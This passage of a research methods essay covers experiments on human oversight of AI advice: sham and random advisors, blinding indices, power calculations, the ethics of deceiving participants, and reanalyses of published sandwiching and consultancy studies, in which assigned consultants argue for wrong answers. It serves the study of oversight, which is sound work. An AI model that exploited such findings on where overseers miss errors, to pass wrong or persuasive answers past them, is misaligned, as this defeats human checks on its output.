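People accept right answers 25 points more often than wrong ones even without advice, so that gap comes from their own knowledge. The random advisor raises acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 22.5 points under the flattering description and by 7.5 points under the other. The 15-point difference is deference, and the remaining 7.5 points could be general trust in AI or anchoring. Participants in all three of these arms would score 62.5%, so the deference could not be detected from scores alone.

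The degraded advisor's gap is wider because people can find mistakes in its reasons. Error detection adds about 15 points under the flattering description and 25 under the modest one. In this example, a modest description makes people more careful as well as less trusting. Researchers could not discover this without crossing the two factors.

The normal advisor needs a separate analysis because its eight natural errors probably fall on hard questions. Researchers should compare those errors with the random advisor's wrong answers to the same eight questions.

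### When people see through the sham

Participants who suspect a sham may stop taking the advice seriously. As in the aneurysm trial, researchers can ask participants to guess whether the AI was real, and then calculate a blinding index. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) compares three such indices.

Bang's index, which was chosen for that trial, compares right and wrong guesses within a single arm. The Simple index is the share of the real arm who guess "real" minus the share of the sham arm who do so, leaving out anyone who answers "don't know". The James index runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when everyone answers "don't know" or everyone guesses the wrong arm. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* criticises giving wrong guesses the highest score, because blinding is rarely meant to mislead people.

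An acupuncture trial shows why researchers should look at both arms. All 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that it was real, and so did 19 of the 21 who had the sham. The Simple index was therefore only about 0.1. Bang's index for the real arm was 1, which on its own would suggest that blinding had failed completely. Researchers using a sham AI advisor also want nearly all participants in both arms to believe that their advisor is real.

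Blinding scores also depend on how an index treats "don't know" answers. In another trial, cardiologists guessed whether an initial interpretation came from an AI system or a sonographer (a specialist who performs ultrasound scans), and 43% of their answers were "don't know". Bang's index was 0.07 for the AI and 0.09 for the sonographers, but the Simple index was 0.14. Researchers can get more "don't know" answers just by telling people to guess only if they are sure, so they should choose the wording and the index in advance. Common cut-offs for Bang's index are 0.2 and 0.3, but Muñoz Laguna and colleagues warn against relying on them too heavily.

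Unlike in a pill trial, a participant in a study of advice may guess that the advisor is a sham because they caught its mistakes, which is the skill the researcher wants to measure. Excluding everyone who became suspicious would remove the best overseers, mostly from the degraded arm. It is safer to keep them in the main analysis and ask what made them suspicious. The researcher can then separate participants who were overseeing the advisor ("the dates didn't add up") from those who noticed a flaw in the experiment ("the loading screen looked fake").

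### Matching the real and fake advice

If the sham's answers are shorter or clumsier than the real system's, people may reject them for that reason. Alcohol researchers try to avoid a similar problem by making placebo drinks resemble real ones. *Empirically based comparisons of the reliability and validity of common quantification approaches* describes a placebo drink that the team poured from a vodka bottle in front of the participant. Out of the participant's sight, the team had misted the drink with alcohol and floated another two millilitres on top.

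For written advice, the equivalents are length, tone, layout and the speed at which text appears. Both reasons for the Suez question have eight words. Irrelevant decoration can also matter. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trusted a model's predictions significantly more when the screen included a heatmap, even if the highlighting was random. If only one advisor had such a display, researchers could mistake its effect for that of better advice.

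The descriptions need to match too. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*) compared an AI that always gave financial advice with one that sometimes withheld it. They described both as deliberate design choices with similar benefits, and tested versions of the instructions on 360 people until readers found them clear and credible. In the Suez study, the two descriptions should differ only in the percentage.

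### The number of errors people see

People change how they treat an advisor as they see it fail. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and cared only about the average payout, would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. People reacted to the errors, but much less than this calculation implies. They may also have bid cautiously because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves.

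Rare errors are also easier to miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in pictures of blood. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew how rare they were. A majority vote of seven students did even worse, because they all leaned towards the same answer. If overseers also miss more of the wrong advice when it is rare, an experiment in which half of the advice is wrong will overestimate how many errors they catch at work. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a similar finding that people noticed more failures when an automated system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

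The best remedy is to compare arms with equal numbers of wrong answers, which is why the random and degraded advisors are each wrong 20 times. Withholding feedback also helps, although people will still notice some errors. To predict behaviour at work, a researcher should add an arm in which errors are rare.

Each person should also be assigned to one arm and see only one advisor, because how often people follow advice can depend on how many of their cases come with it. Raji and Liu (2025) model this problem in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, using judges who receive an algorithm's recommendations. Suppose a judge follows 50% of recommendations when half of the cases come with one, and 70% when all do. If following every recommendation would raise the share of defendants detained by 30 percentage points, an experiment that covers half of each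 judge's cases will measure an effect of 15 points, while full use would produce 21. Raji and Liu tested their models in simulations, so the size of this problem among real judges is unknown.

Participants' behaviour can change during an experiment even when the advisor's error rate is constant. Wolczynski and colleagues found that people who considered themselves financial experts accepted less advice as the experiment went on, although the advice was always sound. They attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement. Randomising the question order keeps such a drift from affecting some questions more than others.

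### Unequal expectations between groups

*The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology*, by Boot, Simons and colleagues (2013), argues that giving the comparison group some other activity, called an active control, removes the placebo effect only if both groups expect the same improvement. Many researchers assume that an active control is enough.

The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies* uses the claim that action video games improve attention and perception as an example. In two surveys of 200 people each, participants watched a video of an action game or of a control game such as Tetris, then said whether playing it would improve their performance on various tests. People expected the action game to help more on exactly the tests where earlier experiments had found that it did. The action games may still have caused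 the earlier gains, but those experiments could not rule out expectation as the cause.

Few researchers check for this. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* found that only 4 of 19 studies from 2016 to 2018 measured expectations. Kosch and colleagues found 27 relevant publications in the literature on human-computer interaction, and only 4 of them used a placebo control.

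In the Suez study, the random advisor's empty reasons could lower expectations after a few questions. Before the main experiment, researchers can show a separate group the description and some sample answers from each arm and ask how well they would expect to do. If expectations differ between advisors with the same description, the samples need rewriting. Researchers should also check that people understand the 60% description, because Kloft and colleagues found that a negative description alone did not stop people expecting a sham AI to help.

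### Too few wrong answers

An accurate advisor gives overseers few chances to catch an error. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the model got 46 of 122 questions right and 76 wrong, but only because the researchers had picked questions on which it was unsure.

Suppose researchers expect people to accept 60% of the random advisor's wrong answers and 45% of the degraded advisor's. They want an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of wrong answers that people must judge in each arm is

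n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

Each participant sees 20 wrong answers. Some people accept nearly everything and others very little, so 20 judgments from one person contain less information than one judgment each from 20 people. To correct for this, researchers multiply n, the number of judgments needed if all were independent, by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of wrong answers each person sees and r is the correlation between one person's judgments. If r is 0.2, the multiplier is 4.8, and each arm needs 816 judgments, which takes 41 people instead of nine.

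If the advisors were wrong on only 2 of the 40 questions, the multiplier would fall to 1.2, but each arm would need 102 people. With 41 people in each of the seven arms, the study needs 287 participants after exclusions. Wolczynski and colleagues recruited 600 people and kept 455 after checks for attention, comprehension and automated responses. At that rate, the study should recruit about 380 people.

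This sample is still too small to show whether the description affects error detection. In the invented results, error detection rises from 15 to 25 points. To detect that change, each of the four arms needs about 1,235 judgments of right answers and 1,235 of wrong ones. That requires at least 62 people per arm, even if all judgments are independent.

More participants cannot make up for too few questions. Suppose the share of people who accept a wrong answer varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The average share across the normal advisor's eight errors then estimates the average for similar questions with a standard error of about nine points, however many people take part.

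### Deceiving participants

The researchers falsely tell some participants that a system giving random answers scored 90% in tests, or that a system with a much better record scored only 60%. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) points out that two of the four groups in the balanced placebo design involve the same kind of lie. In an ordinary blinded trial, by contrast, patients know that they may get a placebo, so researchers withhold information from them but don't tell them anything false.

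Miller, Wendler and Swartzman object that deception denies people the right to make an informed decision about whether to take part. It can also distress them and make them less willing to trust researchers or doctors later. The American Psychological Association's guidelines allow deception only if the study is valuable enough to justify it and no honest method is feasible. They forbid it in research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Researchers must explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data.

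This explanation, called debriefing, matters more when the advice contains false facts. Someone who has read convincing but false claims about a medicine should learn which ones were wrong before going home, even if the guidelines allow researchers to wait. But Miller and colleagues argue that debriefing cannot undo the violation, just as compensation does not cancel an infringement of someone's rights. They propose "authorized deception", in which the consent form says that researchers "have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study" and will explain them afterwards.

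Warning participants that they might be purposefully misinformed could make them all suspicious. In an experiment by Wiener and Erker, 68 psychology students read transcripts from a rape trial and judged who was responsible. Half had read such a warning beforehand, and it had no detectable effect on their judgments. However, psychology students often expect deception anyway, and the warning could matter more in a study of oversight, where suspicion directly affects the result. Researchers could test this by giving the warning to a random half of a pilot group.

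A study can also drop its most objectionable arm. *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments* left out the group that would have drunk alcohol without knowing it. Comparing the three remaining groups could still separate the effect of alcohol from the effect of believing one had drunk it, provided that the two effects are additive.

Researchers can also avoid false statements. Yin and colleagues built four models that had scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% in tests but made identical predictions on the 40 cases in the experiment, so every stated accuracy was true. A researcher could also take a system with a real 90% record and select questions on which it does badly. Participants would read nothing false but would still be misled, so researchers should still debrief them.

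In the fully honest version, researchers tell all participants that the advisor is right about half the time, which is true of both the random and the degraded advisor. If the study includes an arm without advice, this design can still measure what participants know on their own and how well they detect errors. It can't show how people behave when they trust the advisor.

### Planted errors in live work

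A laboratory participant who accepts a wrong answer may lose a small bonus, but in a hospital the person harmed is a patient, who may not know about the experiment. A doctor's consent to the deception does not cover the patient. A planted fault that a programmer misses could also end up in software that other people rely on. If overseers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the other 40 get through unless something else stops them.

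One safeguard is to reveal each planted error as soon as the overseer has made a decision but before anyone acts on it. This could work for a report that a colleague will read tomorrow, but not for a colonoscopy, where the doctor acts immediately. Revealing the errors also gives overseers feedback they would not normally get, which may change the behaviour the researchers want to measure. Investigating planted errors also takes time away from real cases.

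Planted errors are most useful when real errors are rare, but they also disturb the work most in that case. Suppose an overseer reviews 2,000 cases a month and the AI system is wrong in 1% of them, or 20 cases. Reversing 200 correct answers would give researchers enough data much sooner, but it would make errors 11 times as common. The overseer might become more alert, or lose trust in a system that is normally reliable.

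Researchers can avoid endangering patients by using old cases with known outcomes. Doctors can review these in separate sessions, though they will probably realise they are being tested. Researchers can also mix the old cases into the normal queue, as long as nobody can act on the answers. The medical labelling platform that Epping and colleagues studied similarly mixes images with known answers into the unlabelled ones and gives feedback on them. In their field experiment, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these cancerous images when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when 20% were. Even harmless test cases can therefore change how people treat real ones, so researchers should report how many they added and what share contained errors.

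## Published oversight results recalculated

Nobody has run the seven-arm study, but some published oversight results are detailed enough to compare with what participants' deference and own knowledge would produce by themselves. Three such experiments are the first study in *Confirmation bias*, the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, and the consultancy sessions run by Michael and colleagues. None had a sham or random advisor, so the calculations below use assumptions in place of that control.

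*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right AI advice from wrong and act on the difference. But as overseer C showed, people who never look at the advice can appear to have this ability. The first step is to calculate how much more often they can seem to accept right advice than wrong advice by using only their own knowledge.

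### The gap that own knowledge produces

Suppose a person working alone answers a two-option question correctly with probability u, then sees advice. They keep their answer if the advice matches it and otherwise switch with probability s, whichever option the advice recommends. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures s as the "switch fraction". Its measures of appropriate reliance use only cases of initial disagreement, because initial agreement doesn't clearly show that the person relied on the AI.

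The person ends up agreeing with the advice if their first answer already agreed with it or if they switched to match it. The first answer already agreed if it and the advice were both right or both wrong.

acceptance when right = u + (1 − u)s

acceptance when wrong = (1 − u) + us

gap = (2u − 1)(1 − s)

Someone who scores 70% alone and switches in half of their disagreements with the advisor accepts 85% of right advice and 65% of wrong advice. This gap of 20 percentage points requires no error detection. Overseer A always switches, so A's gap is zero. Overseer C scores 75% alone and never switches, so C's gap is 50 points. The two acceptance rates always add up to 1 + s, where s is the switching rate, so a reader who knows both rates and the person's accuracy when working alone can calculate the gap expected without error detection. Only a larger gap suggests error detection.

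The formula assumes that people switch equally often whether or not they know the answer, which is unlikely. Someone who knows 40 answers in 100 and guesses the rest also scores 70 alone. If they never switch on the 40 and always accept advice on the other 60, they accept all the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. These rates add up to 1.6, so s is 0.6 and the benchmark is 16 points. The actual gap between the two rates is 40 points, even though they never examined the advice. In general, people who never switch when they know the answer can produce a gap of up to 2u − 1. A gap that falls between the benchmark and this limit is ambiguous, and only a gap above the limit is good evidence of error detection.

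Advisors also tend to fail on questions people find hard. To allow for this, 2u − 1 becomes people's unaided accuracy on questions the advisor gets right, plus their unaided accuracy on those it gets wrong, minus 1. In the data pooled by Berger and colleagues, these accuracies were about 73% and 57%, and people switched in about 29% of disagreements. The benchmark is therefore 21 points and the upper limit 30. The actual gap was 27 points, so people's own knowledge could account for all of it.

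### Detecting errors and still losing to blind acceptance

A person can detect errors and still score lower than someone who accepts all the advice. If an advisor is right with probability p, rejecting advice raises the score only if people reject wrong answers at more than p/(1 − p) times the rate at which they reject right ones. For an advisor that is right 75% of the time, this threshold is three times the rate.

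*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports on people who used several interfaces to an AI that was right 75% of the time. They rejected 44% of wrong advice and 32% of right advice with one interface, and 35% and 23% with another. The ratios of these rates, about 1.4 and 1.5, are both well below three. Between the two interfaces, d' changed only from 0.31 to 0.38, while c went from −0.31 to −0.56, so the interface changed how readily people accepted advice but had little effect on how well they told right advice from wrong. If the task had two options, people who scored about 60% alone could have produced both gaps in rejection rates without detecting any errors.

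### Four questions about law, medicine and Lojban

In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, each participant got only one question that GPT-3.5 had originally answered wrongly, so the 192 answers to such questions came from 192 different people. This makes simple statistical tests more reliable here than in most oversight experiments.

Participants avoided 72 of the model's 192 mistakes and ended up agreeing with about 475 of its 576 right answers. They accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones, a gap of 20 points with a standard error of about four.

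Participants had scored 55% alone. The two acceptance rates imply that they switched in about 45% of disagreements, so the benchmark is about six points and the upper limit is 10. The observed gap is clearly above the benchmark. It is also above the upper limit, but less certainly, because the uncertainty in the 55% means that limit could be anywhere from two to 16 points. Participants rejected wrong answers about twice as often as right ones, but they would have had to reject wrong answers three times as often as right ones to match the 75% they would have scored by accepting everything.

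The scoring of undecided answers complicates the comparison. The researchers counted participants as right only if they gave the correct answer a probability above 50%, so anyone exactly undecided counted as wrong. In their second study, they counted such answers as half right. If a tenth of the first answers were exactly 50%, counting them as half right would raise participants' accuracy without advice to 60% and the upper limit to 20 points, which is the whole gap. Undecided final answers, by contrast, make the gap look smaller than it was.

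But participants probably knew little at the start. In the published regression, their average initial belief in the right answer was 52%. If they had been certain of the right answer to a tenth of the questions and undecided about the rest, the same method would have given about 61%.

### When the model changed its answer

In 20 of the 72 successes, GPT-3.5 itself had switched to the right answer. Dropping these cases would raise acceptance of wrong answers to 70% and reduce the gap to 12 points.

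This correction is too severe because it removes only successes. In some other conversations, the model probably also changed to the right answer but the participant still chose the wrong one, and these cases would still count as accepting wrong advice. The model must also have changed some right answers to wrong ones, and participants who followed the change would still count as having rejected right advice. Both errors make people look worse at telling right advice from wrong.

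The researchers read only the 72 successful conversations, so the number of other changes is unknown. If the model was still right on three quarters of the questions during the conversations, it must have changed as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. About 24 changes in each direction would fit the 20 successes.

| Treatment of changed answers | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap |
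|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model's original answers | 82% | 62% | 20 points |
| Drop the 20 successes | 82% | 70% | 12 points |
| Reclassify 24 changes in each direction | 84% | 69% | 15 points |

The last row is the most plausible of the three. Its 15-point gap is still well above the benchmark, but close enough to the upper limit of 10 that chance could explain the difference.

### Most of the gap came from one group

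Comparing participants who first read an argument for each option with those who didn't provides a check on the pooled figures. The group with arguments did better on questions the model originally got wrong (p < 0.001). Each group answered 96 such questions, and the two groups had 72 successes in total. An ordinary test gives a p-value that low only if the successes split at least as unevenly as about 24 to 48. Given that split, the two groups' overall accuracies, 69% and 73%, determine the remaining figures.

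| Group | Accuracy alone | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap | Upper limit from own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 56% | 84% | 75% | 9 points | 12 points |
| Argument for each option, then conversation | about 54% | 81% | 50% | 31 points | 8 points |

People who only talked to the model did no better than their own knowledge allows. Almost all the evidence of error detection comes from people who first read an argument for each answer. This conclusion does not depend on the exact split. If the arguments had helped only on questions the model got wrong, the split would be 28 to 44 and the gaps about 12 and 28 points.

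The comparison was exploratory, though, and the planned test that found no significant effect used the strength of people's beliefs instead of their yes-or-no answers. Still, the result fits the evidence from model judges, which gained most of debate's advantage from being given a case for each answer.

In the second study, where people researched GPT-4's answers online, scores were clustered. The standard deviation among people without suggested questions was four points. It would have been about six if each person had an independent 74% chance of getting each of the 48 questions right, so people tended to be right and wrong on the same questions. On average, at least eight in ten must have given the same answer to a question. Misleading web pages could also produce such agreement, but scores varied much more among people who researched without AI.

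### Knowing some answers and accepting the rest

Acceptance rates are not available for Bowman and colleagues' experiment, but we can calculate the score people would get by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

On questions with four options, someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 without the model. Participants' scores without the model give a k of 43% on the exam questions (MMLU), as before, and 31% on the story questions (QuALITY). If the model is right with probability m on the questions they don't know, their score with the model is k + (1 − k)m.

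| Assumption about the model and guessing | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy when asked directly, guesses right one time in four | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Model's best of 20 attempts, guesses right one time in four | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| Model's accuracy when asked directly, guesses right one time in three | 72.5% | 68.5% |
| Model's best of 20 attempts, guesses right one time in three | 77.9% | 74.5% |
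| **Observed score** | **75.4%** | **76.8%** |

In the first row, the predicted MMLU score is within 0.2 points of the observed score, while people scored almost five points higher than predicted on QuALITY. The close match on MMLU is partly luck, because with separate samples of 100 questions, predicted and observed scores could easily differ by five points by chance. The calculation also depends on six assumptions.

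| Assumption | How it could be wrong | Effect on the true prediction |
|---|---|---|
| People either know an answer or guess blindly | They can rule out some options | Lower |
| They know as much with the model as without it | Talking to the model leaves less time to read the story | Lower |
| They always recognise what they know | They doubt some right answers and accept wrong advice | Lower |
| They accept the model's answer to everything else | They reject some right answers for no good reason | Lower |
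| The model is equally accurate on questions people know and don't know | People and the model find the same questions easy | Lower |
| The model is as accurate in conversation as in the tests | Participants get better answers by asking better questions | Higher |

The fifth assumption is probably false. Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers by multiplying the probabilities they gave to each option, so confident people counted for more. If each person had known a random 43% of the MMLU answers, at least one of the four would have known about 89% of them, and the combined score would have been about 92%. The combined score without the model was 66.0%, so much of their knowledge must have overlapped, presumably because some questions were easy for everyone. Many of those were probably easy for the model too.

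This overlap matters because the gain over the model equals the share of questions that people know and the model gets wrong. If the model's accuracy on the questions people know is 10 points above its average, the predicted MMLU score falls to 71.3% with direct questions and 76.1% with the best of 20 attempts. The second figure is again close to the observed 75.4%. So people probably needed to get better answers out of the model than it gave when asked directly, but they didn't need to catch its errors.

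Longer conversations were linked to lower accuracy on MMLU, which fits this explanation. In the 2026 conference version of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues add that accuracy was highest when participants sent the model no messages, and that the replication used a stronger model.

The QuALITY result is harder to explain this way. The same paper argues that the strategy would have been useless there because the five-minute limit stopped people from reading the whole story. That overstates the problem, since people working alone scored nearly twice as well as chance, so they must have found some answers. But talking to the model left people less time to read. If that halved what they knew, the predicted score would be only 65.6% with direct questions and 72.1% with the best of 20 attempts, both below the 76.8% they scored.

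The combined answers also suggest that people used the model differently on the two tasks.

| | Average person | Four people combined | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, alone | 57.2% | 66.0% | 8.8 points |
| MMLU, with the model | 75.4% | 78.0% | 2.6 points |
| QuALITY, alone | 48.6% | 50.0% | 1.4 points |
| QuALITY, with the model | 76.8% | 86.0% | 9.2 points |

Combining people's answers helps when they make different mistakes. On MMLU, the gain from combining answers was smaller when people had the model, as it would be if they all accepted the same wrong answers. Some of that reduction is inevitable because higher scores leave less room to improve. On QuALITY, the gain was larger with the model, even though scores also rose. People with the model evidently made different mistakes from each other, which would be surprising if they were all copying it. This isn't clear evidence that they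 detected the model's errors, because they may have used it only to find passages.

### Consultants who argued for an assigned answer

Michael and colleagues' results require the fewest assumptions to recalculate, because the researchers decided which answer each consultant defended. The table shows how to calculate the values of d' and c given earlier from the judges' acceptance rates.

| Consultant | z (right answers accepted) | z (wrong answers accepted) | d' | c |
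|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.18 (88%) | −0.25 (40%) | 1.43 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.64 (74%) | −1.13 (13%) | 1.77 | +0.24 |

The 88% depends on the assumption that half of the human consultants were honest. The published figures imply that about 54% of GPT-4's sessions were honest. A similar imbalance in either direction among the human consultants would put d' between about 1.3 and 1.6.

Judges seem to have been better at telling right from wrong with GPT-4, but the difference in d' is 0.34 with a standard error of about 0.45, so it could easily be chance. The difference in c is 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.22. What the experiment establishes is that judges were more suspicious of GPT-4, not that they were better at judging it. (These standard errors treat the sessions as independent, although the same few judges took part in many of them.)

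Judges also varied widely around these averages. In Michael and colleagues' statistical model, a typical judge would be right about 86% of the time with GPT-4 as consultant, compared with about 52% for a judge one standard deviation worse and 97% for a judge one standard deviation better. With human consultants, the corresponding range is only about 60% to 86%. The GPT-4 estimates are rough because they come from only 76 sessions.

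Judges' own knowledge explains very little of the gap here. They began within five points of 50% in 91% of debates and within 15 points in 97%. If those probabilities were well calibrated, judges could have scored at most about 57% before hearing any arguments, so their own knowledge could explain a gap of at most 14 points. The gaps were about 48 points with human consultants and 61 with GPT-4. Of the three experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence that judges detected errors.

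It is evidence only about verdicts, though, not confidence. When scored on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, judges gained only 0.01 bits per round from human consultants, compared with 0.09 from human debates, again because of their confident mistakes.

### What a control arm would have shown

Each of these experiments could have included two more groups, one with a sham assistant that never supports any answer and one with a random advisor that gives empty reasons. Both groups would have received the same instructions as the participants with the real advisor.

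A sham advisor would let researchers measure what people know on their own when they have the same expectations as they would with the real model, whether they normally defer to advice or check it. It would be most useful for QuALITY, where talking to the sham could take up as much of the five minutes as talking to the real model did. This would show how much people learn about a story while also holding a conversation.

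As in the seven-arm example, final scores with the random advisor would be almost the same whether or not people deferred to it. On MMLU, someone who knows 43% of the answers and accepts random answers to the rest would score 57%, the same as if they guessed the rest. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people who deferred would score about 53% and people who ignored the advice 55%. Researchers would have to measure how many of the random answers people accept.

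The predictions below assume that people who mostly defer would treat the random advisor as they treated the real one. For Bowman and colleagues' participants, this means accepting its answer to every question they can't answer themselves. People who mostly detect errors would find no support for the random answers and would fall back on their own, agreeing with the advisor only by coincidence. The table omits Michael and colleagues' sessions with GPT-4 because judges accepted only about 44% of its answers overall, so there is no general deference to explain.

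| Experiment | Score with the sham | Random answers accepted if people mostly deferred | Random answers accepted if people mostly detected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and Lojban (two options) | 55% | 72% | 50% |
| MMLU (four options) | 57% | 68% | 25% |
| QuALITY (four options) | 49% or less | 76% or more | 25% |
| Stories with human consultants (two options) | about 50% | 64% | 50% |
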